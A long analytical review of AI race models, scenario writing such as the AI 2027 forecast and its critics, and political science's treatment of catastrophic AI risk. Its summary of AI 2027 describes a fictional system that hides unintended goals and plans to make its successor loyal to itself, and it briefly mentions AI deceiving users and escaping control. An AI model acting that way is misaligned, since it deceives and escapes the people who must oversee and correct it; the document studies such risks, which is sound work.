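Reducing enmity or the winner's advantage is the one policy with consistent support across the models. In every version that includes either factor, reducing it lowers the risk or makes restraint easier, and never does harm. This follows partly from the models' assumptions, since enmity is the reason to cut corners in them, and several of the models share an author or use payoffs taken from another model. But the result holds under changes in timing, luck and information that reverse other conclusions.

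Elsewhere the advice conflicts, and the conflict can often be traced to one question of fact:

| Proposal | Models that favour it | Models that oppose it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal capabilities to rivals | Emery-Xu and colleagues, if m is low | Emery-Xu and colleagues, if m is high | How often a project that is slightly behind wins |
| Help a hostile laggard catch up | Stafford and colleagues, if its crude technology works | Armstrong and colleagues | Whether a state can win, or cause a disaster, from behind |
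| Rely on fear of catastrophe | Roussel and colleagues; Abraham and colleagues | Tan | Whether one side's restraint lowers the total risk |

This is useful to researchers. Two people who argue about whether openness is good can discover that they really disagree about how much luck there is in invention, which historians and economists can study. This is much less useful to an official who has to decide this year. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post, has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom and other estimates. That is an honest way to present such a model, but an official who already wants to race or stop can probably find settings that support that choice.

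An official could instead look for policies that do some good whichever model is right. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This includes making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. In the moratorium model, a country that can withstand a rival's victory has a smaller W. For equal rivals, cutting W from 1 to 0.7 halves the size of the catastrophe needed to sustain a mutual pause, from 1.6 to 0.8, but only if both countries have less to lose by coming second.

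## Can scenarios and simulation games be made rigorous?

An official looking for a policy that would work in several futures needs descriptions of those futures. Race models don't provide them, because they reduce a government to a few numbers and leave out elections, leaks and disputes between ministers. A scenario writer can include all of these, but then has no proof that the ending follows from the beginning.

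Some writers choose the few uncertainties they think matter most and combine them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* uses three: how fast AI capabilities grow (five rates), how well people can control the systems (two levels), and how many developers are near the front (three kinds of competition). These would give 30 combinations, and the paper describes five scenarios. Other writers start from the present and keep asking what would happen next. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* this way, and scrapped their draft many times before they had a story they found plausible.

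A scenario can be useful without coming true. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped design crisis games for American officials, remarked that no amount of rigour lets people list the things that would never occur to them. Working through a scenario in detail sometimes brings up possibilities they would otherwise have missed. It can also expose assumptions. For example, someone who has to describe the first inspection under an AI treaty may notice that they had assumed companies would let the inspectors in.

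Officials can also use a scenario to rehearse decisions, much as a school holds a fire drill without expecting a fire. A drill that reveals a locked exit is useful even if the school never has a fire. A scenario that is useful for rehearsal may still be a poor prediction, because predictions have to meet a different standard. Events that a forecaster calls 20 per cent likely should happen about a fifth of the time.

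### Political science's rules for imaginary events

Political scientists have long reasoned about events that never happened. Anyone who blames Stalin for the failure of the Baruch Plan is claiming that the plan would have done better under another Soviet leader, which nobody can observe. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), edited by Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, proposed six tests for such claims. The tests help to weed out careless counterfactuals, but passing them does not make a counterfactual true. In the same book, Steven Weber argued for applying counterfactual thinking to the future too.

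In *"Imagine a World in Which"*, Naazneen Barma and colleagues (2016) recommended using scenarios more modestly, to find research questions. At their workshops, doctoral students discussed short scenarios set some years ahead, then asked what political scientists would need to know to understand them. For example, a scenario in which one country steals another's AI system might lead a student to study how governments reacted to earlier thefts of military secrets. The student could answer that question from archives, and the quality of the answer wouldn't depend on whether the scenario came true.

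### The story told in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with four others and published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through these main steps:

- **Early 2026.** OpenBrain uses its own AI for research, and its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without it.
- **Mid-2026.** China begins to merge its companies' AI research into one national effort.
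- **February 2027.** China steals OpenBrain's best system, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks.
- **March 2027.** A new system automates coding, with 200,000 copies working in parallel.
- **August 2027.** China sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty and gets nowhere.
- **September 2027.** OpenBrain's newest system makes a year's worth of progress every week. It has goals its makers did not intend, hides them, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

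The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI kills everyone, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, which most scenario writers do not attempt. But 2027 was only their most likely single year for AGI, and their median dates were later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance, and no other year more than 10 per cent, considers 2027 the most likely year but still sees an 85 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive then. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining this to the website in November 2025.

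The table applies Tetlock and Belkin's tests to the story.

| Test | What it requires | How *AI 2027* does |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A precise cause and a precise outcome | Well; the steps have dates and numbers |
| Logical consistency | Linking assumptions that can all hold together | Fairly well, though a very unpopular company meets little political resistance |
| Historical consistency | As few changes to known facts as possible | Well at first; the Chinese merger is a large departure |
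| Theoretical consistency | Agreement with established theory | Well on mistrust between rivals, less well on domestic politics |
| Statistical consistency | Agreement with established statistical patterns | Doubtful; it relies on a trend speeding up |
| Projectability | Further implications that people can check | Very well |

### The argument about the curve

Several forecasts accompanied the story, including one of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". The most detailed attack on it came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One of the two forecasting methods started from the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, then about 15 minutes, and assumed that this length would first double in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability to a version in which each later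 doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Under that version, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

However large n becomes, the total never reaches 45 months. The curve therefore goes to infinity within four years, wherever it starts. Suppose a superhuman coder needs to manage tasks of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours. The formula gives these waiting times, before any allowance for AI speeding up its own development:

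| | Starting from 15 minutes | Starting from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 234 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 months | 45 months |

Under the accelerating curve, assuming that current AI's abilities are sixty billion times more limited delays the predicted arrival date by only eight months, so the forecast makes little use of data on what AI can do now. The critique also found the reasons for choosing this curve weak. One reason was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but that would, if anything, suggest that the true trend is slower.

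Eli Lifland, who built much of the model, checked the critique for factual errors, accepted some of its points and agreed to drop the argument about release dates. A revised version of the model treated the 10 per cent figure as uncertain. The modellers also argued that publishing an imperfect model at least let others see and criticise their reasoning. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* sided partly with them and traced much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a forecasting model must match past data. That is a fair question about details, but a curve has a more basic fault if it gives nearly the same answer for 15 minutes and 15 nanoseconds.

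The team later relied less on this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that task length has "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting, and gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI's help. In a simple version, Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 now and at 20 when AI can replace a company's programmers, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. The wait is 33 months if present uplift is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, and 13 months if it is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey. This forecast does depend on present uplift, so better measurements of uplift would improve it.

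The dates have moved both ways. During 2025, the authors moved their expected dates later, towards those of FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had studied their models and expected slower progress. Then Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding systems had improved faster than expected.

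### How the predictions have fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The predicted score on a test of fixing software bugs was 85 per cent by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue of about $20 billion was slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted. The race between American companies was closer than predicted, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine.

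The later update raised the pace to 70–90 per cent. Todd (2026) compared many forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and counted *AI 2027* among the most accurate. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion.

These percentages depend on how the predictions are averaged and which ones are counted. In the first grading, averaging by category gave 58–66 per cent, but the individual predictions had a mean of 75 and a median of 84. The later grading left out the mid-2025 test scores, including the missed prediction on software bugs, so some of the apparent improvement may come from that change. Outsiders have not been harsher, though. *Checking in on AI-2027* found progress only about a month behind the scenario in autumn 2025. The scenario was then less than six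 months old, so one reader calculated that this meant progress was 20–25 per cent slower than predicted.

Even so, the technological part of the story has been quite accurate for such a specific prediction. The political part has been less accurate. The story predicted that China would be merging its AI research by mid-2026, but according to the update, this had not happened. The theft, the cyberattacks and the failed treaty talks all fall in 2027, so nobody can score them yet. Rising revenue is also not evidence that an AI system will develop hidden goals.

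FutureSearch had expected government intervention, commercial incentives and research bottlenecks to slow AI. In the story, 60 per cent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 10,000 people protest in Washington, but the President backs the company. A footnote dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided and too poorly informed to stop it. That may be right, but it is a claim about American politics and needs support as much as the curve does.

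Publishing a scenario may also change the events it describes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) gives the old example of a healthy bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first weeks. If some were officials who concluded that a race with China was unavoidable and prepared for one, the scenario would become more accurate, but not because it was well founded. Other readers may have concluded that they should prevent a race, which could make the scenario less accurate.

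### Why a good story seems too likely

Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen: AI automates research, research then speeds up sharply, the resulting system has goals nobody intended, its makers fail to notice in time, and competition stops anyone from pausing. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chances multiply, as they did for lessons from history, and all five have a 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, chance of happening.

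If the writer adds that China steals the system, which has a 50 per cent chance, the probability of the whole story falls to 16 per cent. But readers tend to find more detailed stories more believable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked only about the break gave it an average chance of 0.14 per cent. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave 0.47 per cent, though a break can happen with or without an invasion.

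*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post, makes the related argument that readers accept the chain of events in *AI 2027* because it fits together as a story, and that another writer could always tell a story with a different ending. The post is right about any single story, but 33 per cent is the probability of only one route to catastrophe, and there may be others. For instance, OpenBrain's system could have the same hidden goals even if China never stole anything.

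How much the other routes add depends on which steps they share. Three completely separate routes, each with a 33 per cent chance, would give a 70 per cent chance that at least one occurs. If all three need the same first three steps and differ only in the last two, the figure is 49 per cent. Adding more such routes could never raise it above 51 per cent, the chance that the three shared steps all occur. Someone who invokes other routes therefore needs to say which steps they share. There are also many routes to a safe outcome, and a scenario writer looking for danger may not think of them.

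Splitting a story into steps can also make it seem less likely than it is. A cautious person may put 80 per cent on every step out of habit, without asking how likely each one is given the earlier steps. If the right figure for each step is 95 per cent, the five steps together have a 77 per cent chance. Multiplying is still useful because it shows which step two people disagree about.

### What happens when people play it out

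In a simulation game, several people with different aims make up the story together. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies, decide which technologies to develop and what deals to offer, and learn the results from facilitators. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In these games, AI races repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

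The pattern is weak evidence about governments, though players may well learn something from watching their own agreement collapse. If all 43 games had ended in a race, the calculation used earlier for years without nuclear war would imply that at most about 7 per cent of such games would avoid one. That figure would apply only to games with these rules, run by these facilitators, for the sort of people who sign up. A hundred more games would make it more precise but no more relevant to a real cabinet.

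Players also behave differently from leaders. They don't suffer the consequences of a war they start, and they have no voters or generals to answer to. Some will have read the same warnings about AI races as the game's designers, so when they race, they may be acting out an argument they already know. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*, so if such games resemble the scenario, that isn't independent support for either.

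Organisers could learn more by varying the rules at random, as researchers could in the online race experiment. Running the same game with serving officials and with students would help show whether it matters who plays.

The exercise behind *AI National Security Scenarios* was a single one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry discussed five possible states of AI in 2030:

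- progress stalls;
- AI is advanced but not yet at human level, and society is vulnerable;
- two or more actors control superintelligent systems;
- one actor controls a superintelligent system;
- nobody can control superintelligent systems.

The workshop had only one session, so no result could recur. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend international cooperation in all three scenarios that involve superintelligence. The organisers had chosen those scenarios beforehand because they showed neglected dangers, and the CIGI programme that ran the workshop exists to promote international governance of AI. The recommendation may be right, but the workshop did not really test it. The workshop was mainly useful as a rehearsal, because intelligence officials spent a day on possibilities they might otherwise have ignored.

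### Handing the story to an underwriter

In *Dark Speculation* (2025), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Ezell and colleagues, proposes separating the people who invent disaster scenarios from the people who judge how likely they are. The idea comes from terrorism insurance, where the US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The request specifies the street corner, time and wind direction.

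For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a poison and releasing it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters would estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency would publish the story with a revised estimate of the overall risk, then write another. Over time, events would move from the set nobody has imagined to the set somebody has priced. At its simplest, the sum for each kind of event is

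expected yearly loss = expected number of events a year × average loss from each.

An attack with a 1-in-500 chance each year and an average cost of $200 billion has an expected yearly loss of $400 million.

The separation is a good idea, because someone who has spent a month making a disaster believable is poorly placed to judge its probability. Carpenter and colleagues also want each story to include a decision that would have prevented the disaster, which gives officials something to act on even if they distrust the probability estimates.

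But the insurance precedent supports only half of the proposal. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked to estimate losses, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover, but not how likely the bomb was. For AI, the probability is the harder part, and underwriters would face the same lack of past cases as any other expert. If they put the subway attack anywhere between 1 in 50 and 1 in 50,000 a year, the expected annual loss would range from $4 billion to $4 million.

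The probabilities of the stories are also hard to add up, because the stories can overlap. If ten stories each have a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens ranges from 0.1 per cent if they overlap completely to 1 per cent if they don't overlap at all. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which is questionable for extinction. Carpenter and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the process does better than counting only past events, but this is a weak test because such a count would value every unprecedented disaster at zero.

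The rich stories that Carpenter and colleagues want create a further problem, because added detail makes an event less likely but makes it feel more likely. Underwriters are probably susceptible to this too. To check, researchers could give a second group of underwriters only the general category, such as a chemical attack planned with AI's help. If this group's estimate were lower than the first group's estimate for the single detailed attack, the story would have distorted somebody's judgement.

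### Asking who would fight back

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, wants scenario writers to say what people would do as AI spreads. He mainly criticizes two accounts of gradual disaster, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI slowly weakens institutions or takes over human roles until people can't recover control. He argues that in both accounts each change makes the next one worse, and hardly anyone resists. He is less critical of *AI 2027*, which at least has countries moving at different speeds and coming into conflict.

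Jedlička asks writers to specify social mechanisms, meaning causal processes that recur in many societies. People act on their interpretation of a technology, whether or not it is correct. Groups organise for and against the technology. Early choices become hard to reverse, as when Britain settled on a railway gauge in 1846. Countries with different laws adopt the technology at different speeds, and individuals may grow attached to it or rebel against it. Together these processes could cause an upheaval before very powerful AI exists, simply because people expect such AI. Jedlička calls this possibility a "social singularity".

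This would improve many scenarios. *AI 2027*, for example, would have to explain how a President could ignore so much public anger as an election year approaches, when the story gives voters only job training, unemployment insurance and a rising stock market. Readers could then compare the explanation with what governments have done about other unpopular industries.

But a writer could use the list of mechanisms to justify opposite endings, because it includes both attachment to AI, which would speed AI's spread, and rebellion, which would slow it. Jedlička's best-known example of resistance is the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. They are good evidence that people fight back, but they lost. Kulveit and colleagues had already considered a revolt and supposed that AI-equipped security forces would put it down. To answer them, a scenario writer would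 have to say when resistance succeeds, for example when the workers are hard to replace or the army won't fire on them, and then argue that those conditions would still hold once machines could do the work of both the workers and the soldiers.

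## Have political science's standards steered researchers away from the largest AI risks?

Jedlička wants scenario writers to explain how societies would respond to AI, which is a job for political scientists. Some people suspect that the discipline's standards keep its members away from the largest risks. They reason that journals and hiring committees reward papers that identify an effect, so researchers who want jobs choose questions that allow such papers. In their view, questions about unprecedented AI go unstudied because they don't allow such papers.

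Whether political science's standards have steered researchers away from the largest AI risks is itself a causal question. The answer depends on what research the same people would have done under looser standards, which nobody can observe.

### What journals and hiring committees reward

The evidence is strongest for the first step. Torreblanca and colleagues found that design-based articles are most common in the leading journals and among authors at top universities, and that they are cited more often. But these findings do not show that a journal would reject a good paper on AI catastrophe because of its method. Finding out would require information about rejected papers and about papers that researchers never wrote because they expected rejection.

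Even a small preference among editors could have a large effect on careers. Suppose a young professor can finish ten papers before the tenure decision and needs to place three of them in leading journals. If each paper independently has a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, the professor has an 83 per cent chance of reaching three. At 30 per cent per paper, that chance falls to 62 per cent. Someone who thought AI was the more important subject might still put it off until after tenure, as Dafoe intended to do before AlphaGo changed his mind.

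Those percentages are invented, but researchers could measure the preference fairly cheaply. They could show political scientists pairs of imaginary job applicants, vary each applicant's subject and method at random, and ask which one the department should interview. This would separate a dislike of AI catastrophe as a subject from a dislike of the methods used to study it. Real hiring committees might still behave differently from people answering a survey.

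The philosopher Adrian Currie argues more broadly in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019) that a successful science of existential risk would have to be creative, and that science as it is now organised gives researchers too little incentive to be. Currie calls a science "well-adapted" if its incentives suit the problems its researchers face, so the same incentives can help one field and harm another. Rewarding careful execution makes sense in a drug trial, where everyone knows what the question is and roughly how to answer it, but people who study existential risk often disagree about what the question is. Currie was writing about science in general, so the argument makes the charge against political science more plausible but doesn't show how many AI projects researchers abandoned.

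Economics offers a rough comparison because economists adopted strict causal designs before political scientists did. If those designs kept researchers away from speculative questions, economists should have been slower to take up transformative AI. In 2018 Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that economists were moving faster than some other fields. He mentioned Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones, who were considering what such AI could mean for growth and jobs.

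One possible reason is that an economist can build a career on formal models, which do not need data. If so, the lower standing of other kinds of work may hold political scientists back more than the demand for causal identification does. But this compares only two disciplines, and economists already routinely studied growth and employment.

### Fitting AI into accepted terms

The evidence for the second step is mostly advice Dafoe gave students in 2018, to present AI as a problem their discipline already recognised. Besides dual-use technology, he suggested past cases of international cooperation and government support for advanced industries. He thought much of the work could be done inside universities, but added, "we just don't know exactly how yet".

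Students would have little need for this advice if they could describe the subject directly without any disadvantage. But the barrier seems to have been fairly low, since Dafoe had been impressed by how many sympathetic professors he could find at Oxford and Yale.

Recasting a research question can change it a little or a lot. Suppose a student wants to know whether a government close to building superintelligence would skip safety tests. The student might end up writing an industrial policy thesis on whether subsidies helped chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, with a paragraph about safety tests in the conclusion. A thesis on how governments treated safety in rushed weapons programmes would keep most of the original question. To learn whether large or small changes are more common, researchers would have to compare what students first proposed with what they wrote.

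In his September 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe criticised the "product model", which holds that research is valuable mainly for the written answers it gives to specific questions. The model works well for a vaccine project, where everyone knows what the product should be. Dafoe thought researchers helped this model persist elsewhere because they need a concrete story for grant applications and their careers depend heavily on what they publish.

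He estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from what researchers learn, the contacts they make, the newcomers they train and the authority that thoughtful people acquire, rather than from the written product. For technical research on AI safety, he attributed more of the value to the product, though still less than half.

Dafoe's main example was international control of AI. He predicted that any plan written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, but that people would learn a great deal by trying to write one. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped Szilard see that the world would need to control them. But when governments negotiated in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, the rules of the United Nations, business interest in nuclear power and the personalities of Truman, Stalin and Baruch. Nobody could have planned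 for all of this in 1913. Dafoe concluded that the world needed experts who could adapt what they knew and whom powerful people trusted enough to include in their discussions.

If Dafoe is right, a hiring committee that counts articles misses about 80 per cent of this research's value. But he did not explain how he arrived at that figure, and the centre he directed had an interest in persuading funders to pay for training and contacts as well as papers. The essay also supports the charge less than it first appears to. Dafoe thought that the best way to build the field might still be to emphasise good research products, much as governments award grants on scientific merit even though they also want trained people. He also thought the field needed credibility, which scholars earn partly by satisfying demanding colleagues.

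### What the association's volume on AI covers

A large project by the American Political Science Association (APSA) gives some evidence about the third step. According to APSA (2026), the association created a task force on AI in autumn 2025 to lay a foundation for "the empirical study" of how AI affects politics and governance. About sixty scholars contributed to its twelve-chapter volume, which Cambridge University Press will publish in January 2027. The editors released drafts in May 2026 because the subject was changing so quickly, as Nathaniel Persily, one of them, explained in Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* In their description of the book, APSA and the press promise "rigorous empirical assessment" in each chapter.

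The summary by Persily and Tucker (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* gives an idea of the volume's priorities, as do the abstracts of three chapters: *Introduction* (2026), *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* (2026) and *AI and Political Theory* (2026).

| Description | Main concerns it lists |
|---|---|
| Persily and Tucker | Reliable information, personalised political content, surveillance, democratic accountability, concentrated corporate power |
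| *Introduction* | Power of a few AI companies, opaque and unrepeatable results, bias, lack of agreed benchmarks |
| *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* | Rivalry between America and China, chips and data centres, cyber operations, military use |
| *AI and Political Theory* | Algorithmic injustice, the digital public sphere, human rights, possible rights for AI |

None of the four mentions extinction, superintelligence or loss of human control. The security chapter is the natural place for those subjects, but its abstract treats AI as a general-purpose technology instead of a single new weapon, and argues that rivalry increasingly depends on who controls the chips, the data centres and the organisations that put AI to use. It also notes that AI capability is hard to measure or verify, so governments are moving away from arms control towards export controls, standards and voluntary commitments.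 That matters a good deal for anyone who hopes a treaty could prevent a catastrophe, but the abstract does not mention this implication.

The press presents the book as the first comprehensive assessment of AI's effects across the discipline, so its editors would probably have mentioned catastrophe in their summary if they had considered it a central concern. A chapter may still discuss catastrophe at some length without mentioning it in the abstract, since authors use abstracts to advertise their main points.

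These descriptions don't explain why the volume leaves out catastrophe. The emphasis on empirical work fits the charge that the discipline's standards steered researchers away from it, but the omission may simply reflect editors' tendency to begin with the subjects and people they know. The volume succeeds a book on social media and democracy that Persily and Tucker edited in 2020, and Tucker said that studying social media had helped prepare them for AI.

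The volume also includes some speculation. Its political theory chapter discusses whether AI systems might have rights, a question at least as hard to settle with data as whether they might cause a disaster. Political theorists have long asked who deserves rights, and their colleagues do not expect them to run experiments. This fits the comparison with economics, because in both cases researchers took up a speculative question where their discipline already respected a method for dealing with it.

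Whether the volume neglects the largest risks also depends on what causes them. In the 2018 interview, Dafoe named four extreme dangers that he thought could arise even if AI stopped improving: mass unemployment and inequality, a world economy in which a few dominant firms push countries back towards protectionism, surveillance backed by armed robots, and sensors that expose nuclear forces. The volume deals with jobs, corporate power, surveillance and national security. In his 2020 essay, Dafoe added that if democracies become worse at deliberating, they will also manage advanced AI worse. On that view, a political scientist who measures the effects of AI-written propaganda is studying a contributing cause of catastrophe.

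The charge is therefore weaker for structural risk than for superintelligence. It still partly holds, because researchers can study surveillance for years without asking Dafoe's question. They may find that cameras make officials less accountable but never consider whether a government with enough cameras could become impossible to remove.

The association has also encouraged more speculative work. APSA's *International Politics of AI* describes a two-day online workshop in April 2025, for which Benjamin Harack of Oxford invited scholars to discuss arms races and war between great powers. According to the description, extremely significant technologies are rare in history, but researchers can still learn from them. Participants were asked for "research bets" informed by history, theory and the technology itself, and many methods were welcome. This is good evidence that the discipline tolerates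 such work but weaker evidence that the discipline rewards it, since a place in an online workshop does much less for a career than a job or an article in a leading journal.

Other scholars have written about the subject outside the journals. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by experts on technology, international relations and national security, who disagree about when a race to AGI would be most dangerous. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers, so people who want to write about AGI may be going where they can get paid to do it.

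Some political scientists have considered the largest claims about AI and found them unconvincing. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) describes "a great deal of hype" about what military AI could do to deterrence, and gives Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about superintelligence as a prime example. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises Henry Kissinger's last book, written with three co-authors, for assuming that AGI would be decisive in politics because it could outwit and outfight people. If many political scientists share these doubts, they may be avoiding the subject because they think the claims are poor, regardless of what their journals reward.

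Political scientists are probably not avoiding the largest AI risks out of ignorance. *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari's review of work on AI in international relations, opens with a survey of 480 AI researchers, more than a third of whom thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of all-out nuclear war. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a special issue on how AI affects decisions to go to war. That is not a timid choice of subject, but the special issue concentrates on technologies that already exist. Career incentives could explain that focus, and so could doubts about AGI or a wish to help governments with the systems they are buying now.

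### What counts as evidence for a law

Governments face a version of the same dispute when they decide whether to regulate a danger that has not yet caused harm. In 2025 Rishi Bommasani and nineteen co-authors published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*. They want policy to be guided by evidence and also to speed up its production. Narayanan, who thinks governments should ignore probabilities of AI catastrophe, is a co-author.

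Several of the same people advised California's governor. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept many kinds of evidence besides observed harm, including predictions from technical analysis, comparisons with past cases, models, simulations, and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Physicists could predict this because they had a well-tested theory for calculating the damage, but there is no such theory for an AI system that escapes control.

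A scholar advising California could therefore rely on simulations and historical comparisons that a journal would not accept as causal identification. This is reasonable because, unlike a journal, a government that waits for better evidence is in effect choosing to leave things as they are.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call evidence irreplaceable, but argue that setting too high a standard for it leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They also warn that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

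They propose that governments begin with rules that help people find and study the risks. They set out fifteen goals of this kind and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do more. Such rules would help with a circular problem. Suppose a company's private tests show that its system sometimes deceives its users. If legislators will not require companies to publish their tests until someone proves there is a danger, the proof may stay private.

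A simple calculation shows why the standard of evidence should depend on the rule. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, B the harm a rule would prevent if it is, and K the cost of the rule either way. The rule is worth adopting if

p × B > K, or equivalently p > K/B.

Suppose a disclosure rule costs $100 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm if the danger is real. The rule is worth adopting if the danger is more than 5 per cent likely. A licensing system that costs $4 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm is worth adopting only if the danger is more than 40 per cent likely. A legislature that insisted on the same strength of evidence for both would be too strict about disclosure or too lax about licensing. The tests published under the disclosure rule would also help the legislature estimate p before it voted on licences, a benefit the formula leaves out.

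The historical comparisons are less convincing. By 1965 the American Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so tobacco companies were resisting strong evidence about people who had died. Nobody has evidence like that about AI catastrophe. The fossil fuel comparison is closer, because the warnings in 1985 relied heavily on physical theory and computer models of warming that had mostly not happened yet. But both examples are selected on the outcome, since the warnings proved right.

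Casper and colleagues write of "pitfalls," but like Bommasani and colleagues, they accept evidence about harms that have not happened and want governments to help produce more of it. They worry more than Bommasani and colleagues that, in the meantime, a company can use the lack of evidence as a reason to carry on.

### What strict standards protect

In 2017, news reports around the world quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Many people took it as a sign that Russia had joined an AI arms race. Dafoe traced the remark and found that Putin had made it, apparently off the cuff, while talking to Russian students about their science projects on a television programme that also covered space travel and new materials. Putin had also said that Russia would share its AI with the world. Citing the remark as Russian policy was a mistake that a careful historian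 would have caught.

Such mistakes matter more than usual here, because a government that believes its rivals are racing has a reason to race too. Scholars were checking quotations long before the credibility revolution, and doing so doesn't require an experiment. The newer standards catch different mistakes. For example, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions, so readers of their race experiment can tell that the finding in its title was not among those predictions.

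Strict standards may also make governments more willing to listen. Officials considering AI risk hear from companies with products to sell and from campaigners who are already convinced, so they could benefit from advice from people whose work has withstood critics' scrutiny. This defence also lacks good evidence. Gavin thought that his colleagues' emphasis on method had lost them readers outside the profession, and the officials who shaped the plans of 1946 relied on people they knew and trusted. Researchers could test the claim by giving officials the same advice and randomly varying how they describe the study behind it.

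The defence is stronger when it points to how much other work the discipline publishes, since most articles in international relations are not design-based. Dafoe said in 2018 that there was already "normal science to be done" on AI by diplomatic historians, students of institutions and quantitative researchers. Barnhart's study of prestige in the space race and Ding's book on general-purpose technologies are examples of what political scientists can do with historical cases. But both start from events that left records. A young scholar who wants to start from a system that nobody has built yet has fewer successful careers to imitate.

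## Has tolerance for speculation distorted AI risk research?

Scholars who write about AI systems that nobody has built can find readers and funding in the AI safety community, where few people demand controlled studies. Critics think this tolerance has done harm in three ways, any of which could be true without the others. They say that weak claims survive because nothing can refute them, that a narrow community decides what everyone studies, and that the focus on superintelligence draws attention away from other problems.

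### Claims that nothing can refute

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for weak claims in peer-reviewed articles, where they expected arguments to meet a fairly high standard. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for articles that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 entries and removed 45 duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the articles. At least two of the three reviewers read each article and filled in a coding sheet on how it defined AI, how it handled dates and probabilities, and whether it discussed the money, hardware and institutions that AI depends on.

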